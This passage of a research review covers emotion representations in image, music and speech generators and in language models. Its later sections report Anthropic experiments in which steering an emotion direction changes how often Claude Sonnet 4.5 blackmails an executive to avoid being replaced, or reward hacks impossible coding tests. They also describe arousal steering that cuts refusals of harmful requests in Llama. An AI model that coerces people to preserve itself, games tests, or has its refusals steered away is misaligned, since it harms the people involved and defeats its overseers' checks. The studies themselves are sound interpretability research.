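The training examples came from GPT-4, which wrote a neutral and an emotional description for each of 39,843 pictures with human ratings of valence and arousal. The network learned to predict 1.5 times the difference between the embeddings of the two descriptions. This is a form of steering in which the added vector depends on the prompt.

Twenty students ranked sets of five pictures by valence or arousal. Their rankings matched the intended order well, with Kendall correlations of 0.89 for valence and 0.76 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect match. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to express the requested values instead, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.17. Changing the embedding therefore changes the emotion that viewers perceive in SDXL's images.

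The automatic predictor's estimates were further from the requested levels than the students' estimates were. On a scale from −3 to 3, its average error was 1.51 for valence and 1.83 for arousal, compared with 0.69 and 1.33 for the students. If the five requested levels were evenly spaced over the whole scale, scoring every picture as zero would give an average error of 1.8. The predictor may have missed emotion that people could see.

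These results don't isolate an emotion concept. GPT-4's emotional descriptions emphasised colour, lighting and texture, so the added vector may make SDXL draw a dark, rainy scene without representing sadness. The pictures also matched their prompts less closely and often showed human activities that weren't in the prompts. Dang and colleagues compared their method with other ways of adding emotion, but not with random changes of the same size.

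Mannering and colleagues tried the simpler change of blending the embeddings of prompts for different emotions. When they used this to move faces gradually from neutral to an emotion in FLUX.1 Kontext, the typical error was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their own method, which blends the generator's predictions at each step, had an error of 0.29 and produced smoother changes. Blending prompts for a flower's colour also caused sudden jumps, so the uneven response is not specific to emotion.

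### What listeners hear in generated music

*AImoclips* (Go, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether music generators convey the emotion in a prompt. Six systems each generated 14 clips for each of 12 emotion words, such as "happy", "scared", "gloomy" and "calm". The prompts contained only the emotion word and, where necessary, "instrumental". Removing clips with too few ratings left 991 ten-second clips, which 111 Korean-speaking listeners had rated for valence and arousal from 1 to 9.

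For every system, the clips tended to be closer to neutral than the words in the prompts. The systems conveyed arousal better than valence. Listeners' ratings clearly separated the energetic clips from the quiet ones, but the ratings for "sad" and "calm" music overlapped considerably. Music from the two commercial systems, Suno and Udio, sounded more pleasant than intended, while music from the four open systems sounded less pleasant. Go and colleagues suggest that listeners may hear higher-quality audio as more pleasant, which would be unrelated to the text encoder.

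Some of the drift towards neutral may come from the comparison. The target values were ratings of the words alone, and ten seconds of music may not sound as unpleasant as the word "scared". When listeners disagree about a clip near the end of the scale, their average also moves towards the middle, because there is little room for errors in the other direction. Ratings of music that people composed for the same 12 words would show how much of the drift is due to the generators.

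The later *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?* (2026) measured how closely generated music matched the emotion of a source track. With text prompts, MusicGen's output correlated with the source at 0.52 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Unlike in *AImoclips*, the valence errors were smaller than the arousal errors in all five systems tested. A dimension can have both smaller errors and a weaker correlation if the source tracks vary less along it, so the two studies may not disagree about how well MusicGen follows the prompt.

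### Why weak emotion does not locate the fault

A generator may produce a bland picture for "a grieving man" because the encoder failed to represent grief or because the generator is poor at drawing it. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a third possibility, that the generator has not learned to connect the encoder's vectors with the right visual features.

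They showed this with pictures of one icon above another. All their generators had the same design and the same type of encoder, but different training pictures. Generators trained on pictures where every icon appeared equally often in both positions drew new pairs perfectly. When some icons had never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy on new pairs stayed below 100 percent, and below 50 percent for the smaller sets of icons. By analogy, a generator whose training pictures show grief only at funerals may fail to draw a grieving man on a bus, even if the encoder represents grief well and the generator can draw a sad face.

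The strength of the guidance can also weaken an emotion. Many diffusion models make one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combine them:

prediction = (1 − w) × (without prompt) + w × (with prompt)

A larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect. Mannering and colleagues found that w controls emotional intensity, so the same embedding can produce a mild or a strong expression.

In their test of 100 emotion words, the typical error of FLUX.2's faces, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.05 for "happy", 0.31 for "angry" and 0.83 for "droopy". It averaged 0.22 for the basic emotions and 0.50 for the others. The cause of such errors is hard to find. The encoder may represent "droopy" poorly, or the generator may have seen few captions that contain it. It is also not obvious what a droopy face should look like, so even a good picture could miss the target.

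Probing every stage doesn't fully solve the problem. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) trained linear probes to predict people's ratings of 1,000 objects on 229 questions, such as whether a bear is dangerous. The probes had the lowest error at CLIP's output and did worse inside the U-Net. They conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the U-Net only turns it into a picture. But the U-Net might use the information about danger to draw claws and teeth, after which danger would be harder to read with a linear probe. The prompts were also single nouns, so the generator had no sentence to interpret. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with what Spingarn and colleagues found for whole sentences.

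Bypassing the text is a better way to narrow down the cause. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) reports that edits guided only by text did not reliably reach the intended emotion, but that a separate model that predicts valence and arousal could push the same kind of generator towards it. This suggests that the generator could produce the emotional pictures and that the problem lay in the text or its connection to the generator. A probe on the encoder's output could help distinguish the two.

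### Testing the use of emotion directly

A speech generator can receive emotion information without using it. In *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech*, Brito and Candido Junior (2026) gave a generator audio tokens from angry recordings along with a vector describing the speaker's voice. The speech sounded angry when the voice vector also came from an angry recording, but calm when the voice vector was neutral, even though the tokens still contained the angry speech. This part of the study used only three pairs of recordings.

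Brito and Candido Junior then added the average difference between emotional and neutral voice vectors to the vectors of new speakers, which made the speech more emotional. For one speaker, the angry and neutral voice vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.988, so a small part of a vector can have a large effect. Neither input was a text embedding, but the same swap would work for an image generator with several text encoders, where one encoder could receive a joyful prompt and another a sad one.

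Several studies have moved a generator's text embedding in a chosen direction. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) shows that moving CLIP's token vectors can change an attribute of one subject in a picture. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) compares ways of steering a music generator, including one based on text embeddings, and covers the contrast between happy and sad songs. A brief search found no study that erases emotion from a generator's text embedding and measures the effect on the output.

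A proposed experiment would use three kinds of prompt for each scene: one that names an emotion, one that implies it and one that is neutral. Each subject, setting and time of day would have to appear equally often with every emotion, so that erasing fear doesn't also erase darkness. Researchers would then use LEACE to erase the emotion from everything the generator receives. For FLUX.1, this includes both T5's token vectors and CLIP's summary vector, because either could supply the emotion erased from the other.

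Researchers would test new linear probes on held-out prompts to check that the erasure worked. One probe should read all the token vectors together, since removing fear from each vector separately may leave a pattern across them that still indicates fear. The researchers would then generate pictures from the original and erased embeddings, starting from the same noise. As controls, they would remove random directions that change the embeddings by the same amount, and erase an unrelated concept, such as whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. People who don't know which embeddings produced each picture would judge its emotion and check that the rest of the scene is intact.

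Suppose people see fear in 70 percent of the pictures from fearful prompts and 10 percent of those from neutral ones. If erasure lowers the first figure to 30 percent and the random control lowers it only to 68, erasure has removed 40 of the 60 points that the fearful wording added. That would be good evidence that the generator uses linearly decodable information about fear. If the figure stays near 70 after erasure, the generator doesn't need that information, but it might still respond to the word "terrified" through what remains of the word's vector. The prompts that only imply fear would help test this because they contain no such word.

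The experiment should also test the opposite change by adding a fear direction to neutral prompts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a useful control in a speech model. Emotion directions shifted the emotion, while four random directions of the same size left it almost unchanged. Running both tests on a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, with and without sentence context, would show whether the two designs differ as much for emotion as they do for objects and relations.

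## Do language models use the emotion directions that probes find?

Language models use some of the emotion directions that probes find. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding a small amount of a "desperate" direction raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. In a model that processes both images and text, removing the emotion directions caused errors in recognising facial expressions, although most answers stayed correct. It is less clear how much of a model's ordinary output depends on these directions. Some of their effect may come simply from making certain words more likely.

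### Why the results carry over only in part to text encoders

The hidden states that researchers probe in a language model feed into later layers of the same network. Training adjusted the earlier and later layers together, so the later layers could learn to use whatever the earlier ones compute. An image generator, by contrast, is not trained jointly with its frozen encoder.

Language models and text encoders can also have different training goals. A language model learns to predict the next token. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that predicting what a person in a text will say or do often requires knowing how the person feels. An encoder trained to match texts on the same subject has less need for that information.

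Erasing information about fear from one hidden state of a language model may leave the same information available elsewhere, because later layers can use the hidden states of every earlier token. A pooled embedding is all that its downstream model receives, so that model has no other source for the information once it is erased.

Some text encoders are language models, such as the Qwen3 model in FLUX.2. But an experiment on Qwen3's replies shows only how Qwen3's later layers can use a hidden state. The image generator has to learn to use that hidden state from its training images.

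### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, without naming the emotion. They then passed the stories back through the model and averaged the hidden states within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The remaining steps are the same ones Barenholtz used with static vectors. To get an emotion's direction, they subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from the average for that emotion's stories, then projected out the main directions along which neutral dialogues vary. The dot product of a hidden state with this direction measures how active the emotion is at that token. Most of the experiments used a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

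The main axis of variation among the 171 directions correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second axis correlates with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, and they expect that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might give a similar structure. These correlations are therefore not evidence that the model uses the directions.

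Anthropic's scenarios with changing numbers are more informative. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), its summary for general readers, describes one in which a user reports taking some number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction becomes more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" direction becomes less active. The wording hardly changes, but the number alone could conceivably cause the difference.

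A second version makes this unlikely. In it, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the drug and asks for help getting more. The early layers show no clear difference between the two prompts at the number itself. The "terrified" direction separates them only in later layers, most strongly just before the reply. The model seems to have combined the number with the drug, and the result reflects the danger rather than the user's cheerful tone.

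Sofroniew and colleagues also tested negation for specific emotions. In early layers, an emotion word activates its direction about equally after "feeling" and after "not feeling". By the late layers, the activation after "not feeling" has dropped almost to zero, a change that static vectors can't show.

The directions mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming text. They respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, and do not follow any one of them through a conversation. To look for a more lasting record of a character's emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression on dialogues in which that emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or unrelated to the topic. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was between 39 and 83 percent, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing among the 15 emotions.

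When researchers applied this probe to a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, even though it scored well on held-out dialogues.

### Steering Claude's preferences and behaviour

To test whether the directions affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and had the model choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to score players based on wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583. The more an activity's description activated the "blissful" direction, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

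Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77 percent with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions they tested, steering changed preferences more when the emotion's natural activation had predicted them more strongly, with a correlation of 0.85.

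In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test. The table shows how often the model used blackmail in one version of the scenario, with steering strength given as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state.

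| Direction | Subtracted (−0.05) | No steering | Added (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Other emotions provide a partial control. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on how pleasant the emotion is. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

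The directions also affected how often the model reward hacked, meaning it passed a programming test with a trick that doesn't solve the task. On seven tasks with no legitimate solution, the rate rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" at a strength of −0.1 to about 70 percent at +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65 percent to about 10 percent over the same range. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users who were wrong, and subtracting them made it harsher.

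Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that the patterns do not imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly treats their study as evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions.

### Probe accuracy beside steering effects

Three other studies read emotion from a model's hidden states and also steered the same model. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 480 short descriptions of events, written without emotion words. They instructed LLaMA 3.2 3B to respond to each event with each of six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust) and recorded the hidden state of the last input token. For each event, they subtracted the average of the six hidden states from each one, which cancels the event's content and leaves the effect of the instruction.

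A linear probe on these vectors had an F1 of 1.0 at the first layer. This probably reflects the instruction rather than any processing of emotion, because the instruction told the model which emotion to express, and attention in the first layer can pass traces of the instruction to the last token. Before the subtraction, the emotions formed separate clusters only from layer 9 onwards. When Wang and colleagues dropped the instruction and added an emotion direction at layers 11 to 20, the reply expressed the intended emotion in 91 percent of cases.

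*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports much lower probing scores. They found the main directions of variation among sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions. They then tested linear probes within the space of those directions on human-written texts. For English texts, average accuracy was 0.47 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 with the version trained to follow instructions.

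Steering nevertheless worked well, raising the share of English texts for which Llama named the target emotion from 9 to 83 percent. For each emotion, Reichman and colleagues trained a small neural network to shift the hidden states so that the model would favour that emotion's name, rather than simply adding a direction. The result shows that such a shift exists, but it provides little evidence about whether the model normally uses the directions that the probes found.

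In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied valence and arousal instead of separate emotions. They computed a direction for each GoEmotions category and combined these into one valence axis and one arousal axis. To test whether valence and arousal could be read from the axes, they compared the positions of 44,728 words on each axis with human ratings. To test steering, they added each axis to the hidden states while Llama 3.1 8B responded to neutral prompts, and had a separate model rate the replies from 1 to 5.

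| Study | Reading the emotion | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | F1 of 1.0 | intended emotion in 91% of replies |
| Reichman and colleagues, English | accuracy of 0.40 to 0.47 | target emotion named in 83% of cases, up from 9% |
| Sun and colleagues, valence | correlation of 0.71 | valence rating changes by −0.73 to +0.75 |
| Sun and colleagues, arousal | correlation of 0.23 | arousal rating changes by −0.16 to +0.50 |

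The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but steering succeeded in the first two studies even though one probe had perfect accuracy and the other was wrong more than half the time. In the study by Sun and colleagues, valence was easier than arousal to read and to steer. The weak correlation for arousal may partly be due to the test, because arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply. The effects of the two axes also overlapped, since adding valence raised the arousal ratings by 0.49, almost as much as adding arousal did.

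Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, tested steering in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. He reports how similar the emotion directions are to each other, but no probing accuracy. He measured steering partly by how far the hidden states moved along the emotion direction, which ranged from 17 units in one model to 7,591 in another. This is weak evidence of an effect, because adding a direction to a hidden state necessarily moves it along that direction. The stronger evidence is that an independent emotion classifier detected the expected change in the generated text in 37 of 40 comparisons.

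Jeong also found that strong steering can make the text incoherent. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a tenfold increase in steering strength raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, from 15 to 1,870. A classifier may still detect the intended emotion in such output, so a steering success rate means little unless the text remains coherent.

### Steering how a model interprets faces

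In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models that process images and text in the same network. They computed directions for Ekman's six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images. Their method was similar to Sofroniew and colleagues', except that for images they averaged over the tokens that represent the picture.

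They then added an emotion direction at the image tokens while a model identified the emotion in a new photograph. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140. The other five emotions became less likely. Random directions of the same length changed the matching emotion's log-probability by only 0.19. But a large increase doesn't always change the answer. Steering towards disgust made the model answer "disgust" for only 32 of 3,500 images.

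Directions computed from stories worked almost as well on the photographs, with an increase of 4.77. This is strong evidence that emotion concepts hold across text and images, because these directions can't have picked up the visual features of a particular set of photographs. Surprisingly, the story and image directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25.

The two vectors may steer equally well because they share a component that affects the model's answer, while the larger, remaining part of each has no effect. Two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.25 if each has a component of 0.5 along the same direction and their remaining parts are at right angles to each other. This explanation would fit Tiwari and colleagues' finding that a truth probe's direction mixed parts the model used with parts it didn't.

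Xing and colleagues also checked whether emotion steering disrupts how the model interprets faces in general. Steering changed the model's answer about emotion for 47 percent of the photographs but its answer about gender for only 2 percent, so the effect is fairly specific to emotion.

The effect of steering is less specific to the person in the picture. On one set of photographs, steering raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 2.63 when the question was about that person, by 1.78 when it was about the assistant, and by 1.91 when it was about someone who wasn't in the picture. About 70 percent of the effect therefore remained when the face was irrelevant to the question. Much of the effect seems to come from making an emotion a more likely answer to any question about feelings, rather than from changing how the model interprets a particular face.

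### Does the model normally rely on these directions?

Adding a direction shows that it can change the output, but the model may not use that direction when nothing is added. This is a greater concern with large additions, which are more likely to produce unnatural hidden states. The preference experiment with Claude added a vector half as long as a typical hidden state, which turns the hidden state by about 27 degrees if the two are at right angles. The blackmail experiment used a tenth of that strength, which turns it by about 3 degrees, so its results are less likely to depend on unnatural hidden states.

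Evidence from unsteered runs weakens the objection. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six variants of the blackmail scenario and ran each one 50 times. The variants that produced more blackmail generally had more "desperate" and less "calm" activation before the reply began. Six variants is a small sample, and whatever raised "desperate" activation could have encouraged blackmail in some other way. The preference results are stronger in this respect because they cover 35 emotions, and the emotions that predicted choices without steering also changed them most when their directions were added.

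Subtracting the "desperate" direction reduced blackmail from 22 percent to zero, but this does not show that blackmail requires the direction, because subtracting a fixed amount can remove more desperation than was present. If a hidden state has a desperation component of 0.02 and the experimenter subtracts 0.05, the result is −0.03, which may amount to unusual calm. The model could then avoid blackmail because of the added calm, even if its choice to blackmail never depended on desperation. Projecting the direction out would avoid this problem by setting the component to zero.

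Xing and colleagues removed either one emotion direction or the whole five-dimensional space spanned by the six emotions from Qwen3-VL's image tokens at one layer. As a control, they removed random directions or random spaces with the same number of dimensions. Most of the photographs were ones the model had already classified correctly, so accuracy before removal was close to 100 percent.

| Removed from the image tokens | Accuracy, RAF-DB photographs | Accuracy, AffectNet photographs |
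|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| One emotion direction | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| One random direction | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| All six emotion directions | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| A random space of the same dimension | 98.8% | 99.0% |

The model therefore normally uses something in this space to recognise emotions. But this control may remove much less of the hidden state than removing the emotion directions does, unlike the matched random directions that Zhang and colleagues used.

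The model still recognised about 80 percent of the emotions after the removal, compared with about 14 percent expected from guessing among the seven possible answers. Some of the emotion information may lie outside the six directions or be encoded nonlinearly. It may also have reached other tokens before the layer where Xing and colleagues intervened, about two thirds of the way through the network. Their steering had much less effect near the end of the network than in its first half, which fits with information leaving the image tokens early. The test therefore probably underestimates how much the model uses these directions overall.

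Wang and colleagues instead switched off the neurons that contributed most to an emotion direction. Disabling two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the strength of the emotion in the hidden states, and disabling up to 128 had little further effect. They measured that strength by the hidden state's position along the emotion direction, not by the emotion in the reply. The experiment therefore identifies neurons that help produce the direction, but doesn't show whether the reply depends on it.

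### Do the directions simply promote certain words?

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for many steering effects, which they call lexical mediation. Barenholtz cites their proposal, and notes that steering results lie outside what his static vectors can test. A language model gives every possible next token a score by multiplying the final hidden state h by an output vector u for that token. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a steering vector v added in an earlier layer can persist to the end. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the score of a token then becomes

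u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

Steering with v makes any token whose output vector points in a similar direction more likely, even if no later layer responds to v. Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" are equally likely to begin a reply. If steering raises the score of "Sure" by 1 and lowers that of "Sorry" by 1, "Sure" becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "Sorry". The rest of the reply usually follows from the first word, so this small change to two scores can turn a refusal into compliance.

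Sun and colleagues found that reducing arousal in Llama 3.1 8B raised the refusal rate on one set of requests from 20 to 86 percent. Increasing arousal lowered the rate on a set of harmful requests from 87 to 5 percent. Nine random directions had no systematic effect, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the results. They attribute the results to differences in valence and arousal between words typical of refusal, such as "can't" and "sorry", and words typical of compliance, such as "sure".

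Other studies confirm that emotion directions promote related words. In Claude, the "desperate" direction raises the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" direction raises those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Under strong steering, one of Jeong's models repeated the word "contentment". In an example from Reichman and colleagues, steering towards fear made a French sentence meaning "I knew I was taking risks" begin with "I fear" instead.

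Jeong also found that steering Qwen2.5 towards desperation could produce Chinese words for searching, but not the Chinese word for "desperate". He takes this as a sign that the directions contain the experience of an emotion rather than its name. The simpler explanation is that the directions promote many associated words, including some in other languages.

The preference experiment with Claude best answers the objection. Sofroniew and colleagues steered only on the words that described an activity, and the model answered later with the letter A or B. They tested every pair in both orders, so each activity was option A in half of its comparisons. Making "joy" or any other word more likely can't favour an activity whose letter changes between the two orders. Later layers must have responded to the altered description. However, steering may have changed the model's representation of the activity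 itself, making it more hostile, rather than the model's attitude towards the same activity.

The results on reward hacking are less decisive. In a task that required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, the model cheated 30 percent of the time without steering and every time when steered with "desperate" at a strength of 0.05. The steered transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues present shows no clear signs of desperation, so the effect doesn't require emotional wording. But steering could still act through the words the model writes, by making it slightly more likely to choose ordinary words that lead towards a shortcut.

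The vision-language study answers part of the objection because Xing and colleagues added the directions only at the image tokens, so later layers had to carry the effect to the answer. But most of the answers they measured were names of emotions, and much of the effect persisted when the question was about someone else, so later layers may have passed on a general preference for an emotion's name. Steering also changed whether the model called a face "safe" or "dangerous", and anger and fear made "dangerous" more likely, but these words also have strong emotional associations.

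Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding the direction in the middle of the network and projecting it out again just before the model computes the token scores. Any effect that remained would have to come from the layers in between.
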